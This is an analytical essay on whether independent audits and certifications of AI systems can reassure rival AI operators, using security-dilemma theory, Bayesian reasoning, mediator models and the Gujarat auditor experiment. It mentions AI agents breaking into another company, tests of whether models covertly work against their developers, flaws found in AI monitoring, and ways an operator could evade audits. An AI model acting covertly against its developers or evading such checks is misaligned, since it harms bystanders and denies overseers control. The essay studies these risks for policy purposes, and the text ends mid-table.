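# Third-party audits and certifications as evidence between rival AI operators

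## What an audit would have to show a rival

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to let outsiders inspect them. These outsiders, usually non-profit research groups or government institutes, test the models, read internal documents, interview staff and publish some of their findings. They write mainly for customers, investors, insurers and regulators, who want to know whether a product is safe to rely on. A competitor reading the same findings may instead worry about whether the company or state behind the system intends to harm it.

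Suppose two operators are competing, where an operator is the company or state that runs an AI system and is responsible for what it does. Each suspects that the other might use AI to break into its networks, copy its models or shut it out of a market. One publishes an audit of its most capable system. An outside body had inside access for several weeks, found no serious fault and signed its name to that conclusion. The other operator, the counterpart, has been rushing to release its own next model because it feared what its rival was building, and it must now decide whether to slow down.

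In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser on AI to President Trump, argued that nobody could check whether China kept an AI commitment: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues are more hopeful in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They expect competing governments to refuse each other deep access, and they propose independent auditors as go-betweens who could confirm that each side keeps to agreed rules. Whether that confirmation would be enough depends on what the rival needs to learn and on what happens if it judges wrongly.

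### Two ways to misjudge a rival

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why it is hard to guess a rival's intentions. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast, a merchant fleet or colonies, whatever Britain intended. To other states, a state that wanted only safety looked much like one that wanted more.

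An operator is security-seeking if it wants to protect itself and would attack or exploit a rival only if it feared that rival. It is expansionist if it would exploit a rival whenever it stood to gain. A real operator can be both frightened and greedy, but the two types are enough to describe the mistakes.

In the spiral model, the counterpart can mistake a security-seeking rival for an expansionist one, and so it threatens, restricts and races. This makes the rival, which was only afraid, more afraid. The rival responds in kind, and the counterpart takes the response as proof that it was right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching memo on Jervis's work, adds that the punishing side tends to conclude that its first punishment was too mild, so two parties with small differences can end up at war.

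The counterpart can instead mistake an expansionist rival for a security-seeking one. It makes concessions, and the rival takes them as a sign of weakness and asks for more. When the counterpart finally sets a limit, the rival does not believe it. The memo calls this the deterrence model, though Jervis wrote only of "deterrence". In a later article, *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis tied the spiral to the First World War and the failure of deterrence to the Second, but conceded that neither war fits its model closely. He also observed that people who argue over the two models mostly agree about how the world works but disagree about what a particular state wants.

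That is why evidence about the rival is worth having, and why assuming the worst is not safe, even though it sounds cautious. Jervis cites the American defence official Richard Perle's argument that the US should build up arms if in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turn out to be peaceful, the only loss is money. The argument leaves out how a frightened rival would respond. An AI company that moves faster whenever it has doubts about a competitor reasons the same way.

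Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume that others can see their peaceful motives, so they mistake a defensive reaction for unprovoked malice. They also discount friendly acts. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, saw a threat in Khrushchev's arms cuts of the mid-1950s, and American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet signature on the 1955 treaty that restored Austria's independence. A clean audit is undramatic and cooperative, so Jervis would expect a suspicious rival to undervalue it. But his evidence consists of individual episodes rather than a count of cases, and he warns against blaming every quarrel on misunderstanding. Japan and the United States grew steadily more hostile through the 1930s mainly because their aims in China clashed.

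### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Press reports use several terms for outside scrutiny interchangeably, and a rival that does the same will misread the evidence it receives.

An evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do, for example by giving it two hundred software flaws to exploit and counting its successes. An audit is broader. An outside body systematically examines a system or an organisation against claims or standards, using information that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues include access to non-public information in their definition, and they want auditors to look at staff, governance records and computing logs as well as models. So an auditor might run the same test, then check that the company ships the model it submitted, that the filter described in its documents is switched on, and that nobody overruled the safety team the week before release.

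A certification is a formal statement, usually valid for a set period, that an audited thing meets a named standard. A familiar example is the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, which appears on 22 billion products a year according to Brundage and colleagues. A certificate shows only that the auditor found the standard was met. The reader still has to find out what the standard required and how much the auditor took on trust, which Brundage and colleagues would like auditors to state as a graded assurance level.

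For a rival, the content of the standard matters more than whether the operator passed. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse of AI by malicious people, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence. These categories are sensible for a customer or a regulator, but none of them singles out an operator that deliberately uses a well-behaved, well-guarded system against a competitor.

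### The counterpart's five questions

What the counterpart wants to know comes down to five things:

1. What can the system do?
2. Does it obey its operator?
3. What does the operator intend towards me?
4. Does the operator have other systems that it has not shown me?
5. Will all this still be true next month?

Evaluations bear most directly on capability, but their results are hard to interpret because a model that finds vulnerabilities in software can help either patch or exploit them. In the interwar disarmament talks, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga complained that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis thought the problem less hopeless. Fortifications cannot occupy territory, for example, and where the tools of protection differ from the tools of attack, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they build. A rival might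 therefore learn something from an audit that found a capability with no plausible defensive use, or found that the operator had left such a capability out. Most general-purpose models will fall between these cases, with capabilities that serve both attack and defence.

Much current work tests whether AI systems obey their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors with which OpenAI has signed agreements, will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether its safeguards would detect this. This matters to a rival because a system that escapes its operator's control can hurt bystanders. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. But a good result removes only the fear of accidents. An obedient system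 is as dangerous as whoever gives it orders, so a rival facing an expansionist operator might prefer to hear that the system does not work.

Auditors can say least about intention, which matters most. Jervis doubted that historians can always establish what a state intended, even afterwards with every record open. The historian Robert Seton-Watson claimed that the fiercest Russophobe in Disraeli's cabinet would have calmed down if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replied that Seton-Watson might be right, but that if the British had had such access, the Russians could have used it to deceive them, and the telegrams would have stopped being credible. An auditor who reads board minutes faces the same problem, because directors who know that an outsider will read the minutes can write them for the outsider.

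Two operators can partly avoid the problem of judging each other's intentions by agreeing on specific limits and checking whether they are kept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, treating verification as a way for countries to gain confidence that others are keeping shared safety commitments. Checking compliance is easier for an auditor than judging intentions, but it gives less assurance, since an expansionist rival may keep every term of an agreement while it waits for a better moment to expand.

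An audit would have to show a rival that it covered everything relevant, including systems the inspected party did not declare. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty of high-assurance auditing, because someone has to confirm that no training run or model has stayed hidden. Even an honest and thorough audit of one model can miss a second model in another building, and an operator with something to hide would presumably keep it in the undeclared model.

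An audit can go out of date because the system changes or because its operator does. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse automatically when their assumptions fail. In a recent review, METR and Redwood Research, two American safety non-profits, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July 2026 and announced their findings on 22 October. By then OpenAI had been expanding the monitoring and said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers had not verified the patches. More frequent testing does not help with changes in the operator. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is demonstrably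 peaceful today may become dissatisfied later.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

Since no audit answers all five questions, the counterpart has to treat a clean result as evidence of some limited strength. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how limited. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the rival is security-seeking divided by the probability that it is expansionist:

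*odds after the audit = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the operator is security-seeking than if it is expansionist.

Suppose the counterpart starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each type, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that an honest auditor would pass 90% of security-seeking operators and 20% of expansionist ones. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the rival passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. The odds that it is security-seeking become 4.5 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

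Now suppose the counterpart thinks there is an even chance that the auditor passes everyone. The auditor need not be corrupt, since Kydd, in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), argues that even a neutral go-between who wants peace has a motive to distort the truth. A security-seeking operator now passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95, and an expansionist one with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. The ratio falls to 0.95/0.60, about 1.6, and the probability that an operator that passes is security-seeking reaches only 0.61. Doubt about the auditor removes most of the audit's value as evidence, even if the auditor did exactly the same work.

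| What the counterpart believes about the audit | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of security-seeking, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest; 90% and 20% pass | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Even chance that the auditor passes everyone | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Honest; both types pass equally often | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

More audits by the same doubtful auditor hardly help. If the rival passes twice, the combined likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, assuming an honest auditor's two results would be independent of each other. A third pass lowers the ratio slightly, because an auditor who passes everyone would also produce an unbroken run of passes. Two passes from separate auditors whom the counterpart trusts would give 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, if the auditors did not share the same blind spots.

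A rival that suspects an auditor only of being too lenient should discount a pass but can still give a failure full weight. If an honest auditor fails 10% of security-seeking operators and 80% of expansionist ones, a failure is eight times as likely for an expansionist operator. An even chance that the auditor passes everyone halves both rates and leaves that ratio unchanged. This gives some weight to a finding that METR published in late 2026, after Anthropic had invited it in. METR judged that the company's own public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so a competitor learned more about the direction of the error than about its size.

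The probability at which the counterpart should relax depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If relaxing in front of an expansionist rival is nine times as harmful as staying on guard against a harmless one, the counterpart should relax only when the probability that the rival is harmless is above 0.9, so neither 0.61 nor 0.82 is enough. Jervis makes the same point with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because the sea protected it, but Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait. Two counterparts may therefore believe the same audit equally and rightly respond differently. A probability of 0.61 might still justify a small step that the counterpart can reverse.

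The main concern for anyone designing audits for this purpose is the bottom row of the table, where both types of operator pass equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the result does not change the counterpart's estimate, however honest and careful the auditor was. This could easily happen with AI. An expansionist operator also wants models that obey it, weights that nobody can steal and products that do not embarrass it, so it will work hard to pass tests of those things. Jervis remarks that bulletproof vests are as useful to criminals as to policemen, and that Hitler, too, built a line of forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected those forts to change the minds of Central European governments once they saw that France could no longer march into Germany. An honest inspector would have reported that the forts were sound and could not be used to invade anyone, which would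 not have revealed Hitler's aims. To change the counterpart's estimate, the auditor would need a test that an expansionist operator is likely to fail or refuse, such as a search for undeclared systems.

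## When a third party is believed: bias and pay

A clean audit means little to a rival who suspects the auditor would have passed anyone. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on what the auditor wants and who pays it. Political scientists have worked out what a mediator must want for either side to have reason to believe her, and economists have tested how inspectors' reports change when the inspected party stops paying them.

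### A mediator who only wants peace

Kydd's claim that a neutral go-between has a motive to distort the truth comes from a bargaining model. Two players dispute a territory worth 1. Player 1 holds 0.6 of it and would rather keep that than fight. Player 2 holds 0.4 and may be willing to fight for more. Player 1 makes a single offer. If player 2 accepts, they split the territory as offered. If player 2 refuses, they go to war, which player 1 would win with probability 0.4. The winner takes the whole territory, but each side also loses something by fighting.

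Player 2 can therefore expect 0.6 from a war, minus the cost of fighting, which only player 2 knows. Player 1 thinks this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. If the cost is below 0.2, player 2 does better by fighting than by keeping the 0.4 it already has. If the cost is above 0.2, a threat to fight for more is a bluff. A generous offer avoids war but may give land to a bluffer, while a low offer may start a war that player 1 did not want.

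Player 2 cannot convince player 1 that it will fight just by saying so, because a bluffer would say the same thing. A bluffer would also lie to a mediator, so a mediator who only passes on what player 2 tells her gives player 1 no useful information. She needs information of her own, perhaps from spies. In the model, she receives a signal that player 2 is either likely or unlikely to fight, and in this example the signal is right 60% of the time. She then tells player 1 which signal she received, or lies about it.

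Her choice depends on her payoff. This is player 1's expected share of the territory multiplied by her bias, minus 0.3 if there is a war. With a bias of 1 she wants exactly what player 1 wants, since war also lowers player 1's payoff by 0.3. With a bias of 0 she only wants to avoid war. With a negative bias she favours player 2.

The table shows what happens if her signal suggests that player 2 is unlikely to fight and player 1 believes whatever she says. The figures come from applying the formulas in Kydd's appendix to the values he chose for his illustrations.

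| What she tells player 1 | Share player 1 then tries to keep | Risk of war | Her payoff if she only wants peace | Her payoff if she wants what player 1 wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: player 2 is unlikely to fight | 0.50 | 20% | −0.06 | 0.420 |
| A lie: player 2 is likely to fight | 0.42 | 3% | −0.01 | 0.406 |

A mediator who only wants peace will warn player 1 that player 2 would fight, even when her signal suggests otherwise. If player 1 believes the lie, player 1 becomes more generous, which nearly removes the risk of war. But she would give the same warning if it were true, so player 1 learns nothing from it. In the terms used for audits, its likelihood ratio is 1.

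A mediator who shares player 1's interests tells the truth, because she too would regret giving land to a bluffer. With these numbers, her bias must be between 0.78 and 1.38 for this to hold. A mediator with a higher bias, whom Kydd calls "more royalist than the king", would care so much about the territory that she would urge player 1 to stand firm even against an opponent she expected to fight.

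He takes the model to show that mediation makes conflict less likely. In this example, though, an honest mediator leaves the average risk of war at 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. The risk is 20% after one signal and 5% after the other. Player 1 gains only because its offers fit its opponent better. An honest mediator will sometimes have to say things that make conflict more likely, and a listener has no reason to trust a mediator who would never do so.

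Kydd illustrates the argument with two real mediators. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to persuade Argentina's generals to withdraw from the Falkland Islands, which they had just seized from Britain. He sent an envoy to warn their leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he admitted that his sympathies lay with the British, and a friend of Britain would have given the same warning if Britain had been bluffing.

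In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. The Russians told Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia sided with Serbia, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate NATO's resolve. But months of bombing might have made Milosevic give in anyway, and Kydd cites a counterargument that Russia had stopped backing Milosevic by then and that the invasion threat mattered little.

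### An auditor who would have warned the counterpart

Haig told Galtieri that the other side was dangerous and that he should give way, whereas an auditor who issues a clean report tells the counterpart that the operator is harmless and that it can relax. The numbers in the bargaining model do not apply here, because the counterpart wants to know whether the operator would take advantage of it, not whether the operator would fight if pressed. But the counterpart can still ask whether this auditor would have reported a problem if it had found one.

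Kydd (2005) modelled this kind of mistrust in *The Honest Broker*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and these types closely match security-seeking and expansionist operators. A mediator who knows something about each player's past behaviour privately tells each one whether to trust the other.

If a third party cares only about getting the two players to cooperate, she will vouch for both whatever she knows, so neither should believe her. If she favours player 1, she can be honest with player 1 about player 2, because she does not want her own side to suffer, but she cannot be honest with player 2 about player 1. For both to believe her, she must prefer no cooperation to either side exploiting the other, which Kydd calls being exploitation averse.

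An audit of one operator for one rival needs only half of this, since the auditor only has to care whether the rival is harmed. A simplified example shows how much the auditor has to care. Suppose the auditor gains 1 if the rival relaxes and the operator proves harmless, and loses L if the rival relaxes and the operator exploits it. If the auditor does not vouch, nothing changes. An auditor who privately thinks the operator is harmless with probability q will vouch whenever q is greater than L/(1 + L).

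The auditor vouches for every operator if L is 0, and for any operator that is more likely than not to be harmless if L is 1. A counterpart with the nine-to-one stakes described earlier needs a probability of harmlessness above 0.9, so it can act on the auditor's word without further checks only if L is at least 9, meaning that the auditor takes the counterpart's losses about as seriously as the counterpart does. If L were 99, the auditor would vouch only for operators whose probability of being harmless is above 0.99. Its approval would be very convincing, but it would refuse many harmless operators, so the counterpart could learn little from a refusal.

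The counterpart therefore has most reason to believe an auditor on its own side, which is the kind the inspected operator least wants to admit. Such an auditor would see model weights, security arrangements and plans, and might pass them on. Even if it leaked nothing, it might treat every ambiguous finding as a threat. The operator would prefer an auditor who understands its business and wishes it well, but the counterpart will discount that auditor's report as Galtieri discounted Haig's warning. Argentina and Brazil dealt with this problem by sending inspectors into each other's nuclear plants, but that arrangement requires each side to accept inspectors it has reason to fear.

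Third parties who know one side well also tend to sympathize with it. Kydd observes that Haig could judge whether Britain would fight because he had dealt with British officials for years, and that this had also made him partial to them. An auditor who has worked inside an operator for a long time would know best where to look for problems, but might also have come to share the operator's view of its rivals.

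### What an impartial auditor would care about

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, appears to contradict the case for a biased mediator. He used a bargaining model and a statistical study of international disputes, and concluded from both that impartial mediators generally do better.

Much of the disagreement arises because Kydd and Rauchhaus mean different things by impartial. Kydd's unbiased mediator in 2003 did not care how the players divided the territory. Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers an outcome between the two settlements on offer, so she has a reason to resist one that goes too far either way. When Kydd compared the models, he noted that in both, a mediator who cared only about avoiding war was ineffective. His own work on trust then supported moderate mediators. According to the published version, Kydd (2006), a mediator in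 a single encounter can build trust only if she cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and is not too averse to conflict.

By this standard, the usual way of claiming impartiality can backfire. George Mitchell, the American senator who mediated in Northern Ireland, told the parties that his only interest was to help them and the people there. Kydd points out that if they had taken this to mean he had no view about the outcome and only wanted the conflict to end, they should not have trusted his assurances about each other. An AI safety organisation whose main aim is to slow down a race between two companies has the same difficulty. It would be more convincing if both companies could see that it would rather let the race continue than let one trick the other into a false sense of security.

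The historical evidence is inconclusive. Kydd cites research by Patrick Regan that associates neutral interventions with longer conflicts, and a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which challengers did worse if they were allied to the mediator. Gelpi's result fits the prediction that mediators win concessions from their own side, but a powerful ally can also win them through bribes or threats. Rauchhaus's data support the case for impartial mediators, but the bias ratings in that data are based on such things as visible aid, public statements and past relations. A country that sends no aid to either side may be deeply worried about one exploiting the other, or may not care at all.

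### Evidence, and how much of it an auditor reveals

Kydd's mediator relies on what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. An auditor, by contrast, can publish test results, and if the counterpart can repeat the test, the auditor's loyalties hardly matter. The economist Roberto Corrao calls such information hard, because others can verify it.

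This helps less between rivals than elsewhere, because a company will not give a competitor its weights, internal messages or computing logs to check the auditor's work. The rival sees mostly the auditor's conclusion, so the audit's findings about intentions or hidden systems are likely to reach the rival as cheap talk. The auditor can also choose which findings to publish.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modeled a certifier that learns the quality of what a seller offers and decides how much to reveal to buyers. He showed that in a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

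Suppose, for example, that product quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and a certifier approves every product except those at the very bottom. If every seller buys a certificate, buyers pay 50 for a certified product, which is the average quality, and nothing for an uncertified one, which they assume to be worthless. Even a very poor seller will then pay nearly 50 for a certificate to avoid that assumption. If the certifier published exact scores instead, its most profitable single fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, for an average of 12.5 per seller. The certifier therefore earns more from the certificate, even though it gives buyers almost no information about quality.

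A certificate that reports only a pass could work in the same way for an AI system. Operators would pay to avoid looking like the one company that could not get certified, and once they all had a certificate, a rival would learn almost nothing from it. However, the result depends on the assumptions of the model. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* (Quesada and Peyrache) describes a seller with no other means of signalling quality and a certifier that can discover the truth and commit to a disclosure rule. AI operators can signal in other ways, and their auditors may fail to discover the truth. *A monopolistic market for certification* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997) lets producers choose how much quality to supply, and finds that the amount a certifier discloses strongly affects that choice. An operator that expects only a pass or a fail has little reason to exceed the pass mark.

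Letting the inspected side commission the audit still has an advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certificates bought by sellers with certificates bought by buyers. A missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide if sellers are the ones who buy certificates, but buyers learn nothing about the product from its absence if they are the ones who buy them. An operator could likewise treat a rival's failure to seek an audit as a bad sign, but only to the extent that harmless operators usually seek one. A security-seeking company might refuse just to protect its secrets.

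### When a good reputation means leniency

Auditors also have reputations to lose. In a repeated version of his trust model, Kydd supposes that nobody hires a mediator again after she vouches for a player who then defects. She benefits from lying only if her immediate gain exceeds the value of her future work multiplied by how much the lie raises her risk of losing that work. A mildly biased mediator may therefore be honest, but a strongly biased one will not be. Bill Clinton, mediating between Israelis and Palestinians in 2000, stood to gain enormously from a deal and could not count on another chance of that size. The merchant judges of medieval trade fairs, who kept records of which traders had broken contracts, expected to return and so had more to lose by lying.

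This only works if people eventually discover the lie and the party it deceived can punish the liar. An operator might use a hidden model against a competitor for years before anyone noticed, if anyone ever did. And if the operator alone chooses the auditor, the counterpart cannot dismiss one that misled it, and operators may even seek that auditor out.

Credit rating agencies have faced this conflict since the early 1970s, when they stopped charging the investors who used their ratings and began charging the companies that issued the securities (Corrao). *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Leading AI companies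 also invite their own assessors, though the terms vary.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing who hires and pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required the dirtiest plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

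The system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

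The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. In about half of them, which the researchers picked at random, they changed the arrangements in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant. The typical back-check took place ten days after the audit.
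- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of these too, without telling their auditors. For airborne particulates, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between three-quarters of it and the full limit, but the back-checks found 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have been writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

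Under the new arrangements, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they were assigned at random and paid from the pool, so the drop was not simply because more honest firms took part.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly a pass indicated that a reading was truly within the limit, assuming that auditors passed every such reading. The likelihood ratio here compares readings within the limit with readings above it, not security-seeking operators with expansionist ones.

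| All pollutants | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Further readings falsely reported within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violating readings that passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

The auditors were still sometimes dishonest, placing 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, where the back-checks found 14%. The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that each change depended on the others, since higher pay without checks would leave room for bribes, and checks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

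About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangements than at the others, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants had reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in each group.

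### Why independence from the operator is not enough

The Gujarat experiment suggests that an auditor can be believable without being on the counterpart's side. In cheap-talk theory, a stranger whom you ask for the time will usually tell you the truth, because she has no stake in what you do with her answer. Random assignment and central payment moved the auditors closer to that position, and the checks and bonuses gave them a reason to be careful whether or not they cared about the people who breathed the air. An AI auditor might likewise become believable because it is rewarded for accuracy, whatever it thinks of either rival.

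But someone has to run the arrangement. In Gujarat the plants had to accept the auditor because the regulator had authority over them. Two companies in the same country could have a common regulator, though each might suspect it of favouring the other. Rival states have no regulator with authority over them both. If the American government assigned and paid the auditors of American AI companies, those auditors might be entirely independent of the companies, but a Chinese counterpart would still have reason to think they wanted America to win.

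The accuracy bonus also requires that a second inspector be able to repeat the measurement. Particulates leave through a known chimney, so an engineer can return ten days later and measure them with the same equipment. A second team could likewise rerun a test of an AI model's hacking skill. But it could not measure an operator's intentions or test an undisclosed model, just as the Gujarat auditors could not have revealed a factory missing from the regulator's list.

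The rival might accept an auditor paid from a common pool if it could choose the people who repeat a random fifth of the tests. But the operator would then have to let in inspectors its rival chose, which it wanted to avoid.

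## Outside assessors inside American AI companies, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed inspectors in during 2026, but none chosen by a rival. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups to study its models, including some it had not released. By early December, a senior researcher at one of the groups was complaining publicly about how little the group could see.

A competitor could learn more from such an arrangement if the assessors check more for themselves. Brundage and colleagues had proposed a scale for this in January. Several of those colleagues worked at Apollo Research, METR or Transluce, three of the groups OpenAI later chose, so the scale may partly reflect what assessors wanted.

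### Four levels of assurance

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they do | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, which they can query with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities; interview key staff | Already |
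| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use and of decisions | Repeat some of the company's own tests; check that customers get the audited model; interview staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; internal messages about safety | Follow training runs and releases as they happen; search for undisclosed training | Perhaps early 2027 |
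| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and the buildings themselves | Inspect without warning; take hardware apart to look for tampering; reward whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027 |

The 2027 dates depended on heavy investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues guessed that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the higher levels several million dollars a year.

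After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Auditors at this level accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so the finding covers only the system they were shown. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They could catch carelessness or a company that reported only its best test results, but they would probably miss a hidden training run.

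AAL-3 auditors look for concealment. If the company's computing records are reliable, they should notice a large training run that it left out. But they assume that their monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company that set out to deceive them would attack those assumptions, for instance by tampering with the hardware that produces the records. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and a frightened rival is likely to expect that.

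Only AAL-4 is meant to hold up against determined, well-funded deception, which is why it is called "treaty-grade". Several audit teams, chosen independently and sharing no tools or suppliers, check the same company, so a deceiver would have to fool all of them. Other specialists attack the verification methods to find weaknesses. An evasion technique that nobody had thought of could still succeed.

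The proposal that auditors could act as intermediaries between competing governments depends on the top level, AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for checking American and Chinese cooperation on basic safety standards. They also point out that rival governments have sometimes inspected each other directly, as they did with missile facilities. In January 2026 they thought AAL-4 infeasible, so by their account auditors could not yet serve as intermediaries.

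### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An audit can be accurate about the systems it covered and still mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. An AI company runs many systems, including research models, versions customized for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors might find the public chatbot well controlled and never see the internal agent that can change the company's code.

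Another problem is configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but the company connects it to a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to a different version. A model that was harmless when it could only answer questions may be dangerous once it can run programs on the internet.

These mistakes matter more to a rival than to a customer. An audit of a product covers most of what its customers need to know, but a rival is exposed to every system the company runs, and the one it fears most may never go on sale. A company can also easily create drift on purpose, by switching a filter on for the inspection and off afterwards. AAL-2 auditors would check that the model they tested is the one in use, and later levels add continuous monitoring.

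### From a promise to four agreements

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge on 12 September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges what followed against the two pledges.

Six days later, over a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

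- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and do not tie their pay to what they find.
- Each company brings in several organisations and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited check for secrets such as customer data.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering results, and the evaluators' funding survives such results.
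- Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories were concerned that a company might pressure its inspectors, but they did not ask for rivals to have any say in choosing the inspectors. They would let the company pay as long as the amount did not depend on the findings, whereas Brundage and colleagues would require outside money from AAL-3 upwards. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the source of the money matters.

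On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said it had committed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Such an auditor would examine whether a company's controls work, a much narrower task than Altman's pledge implied. When OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, it presented them as support for the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention the pledge.

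The four groups have different tasks. Two focus on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, or on the results of that training.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
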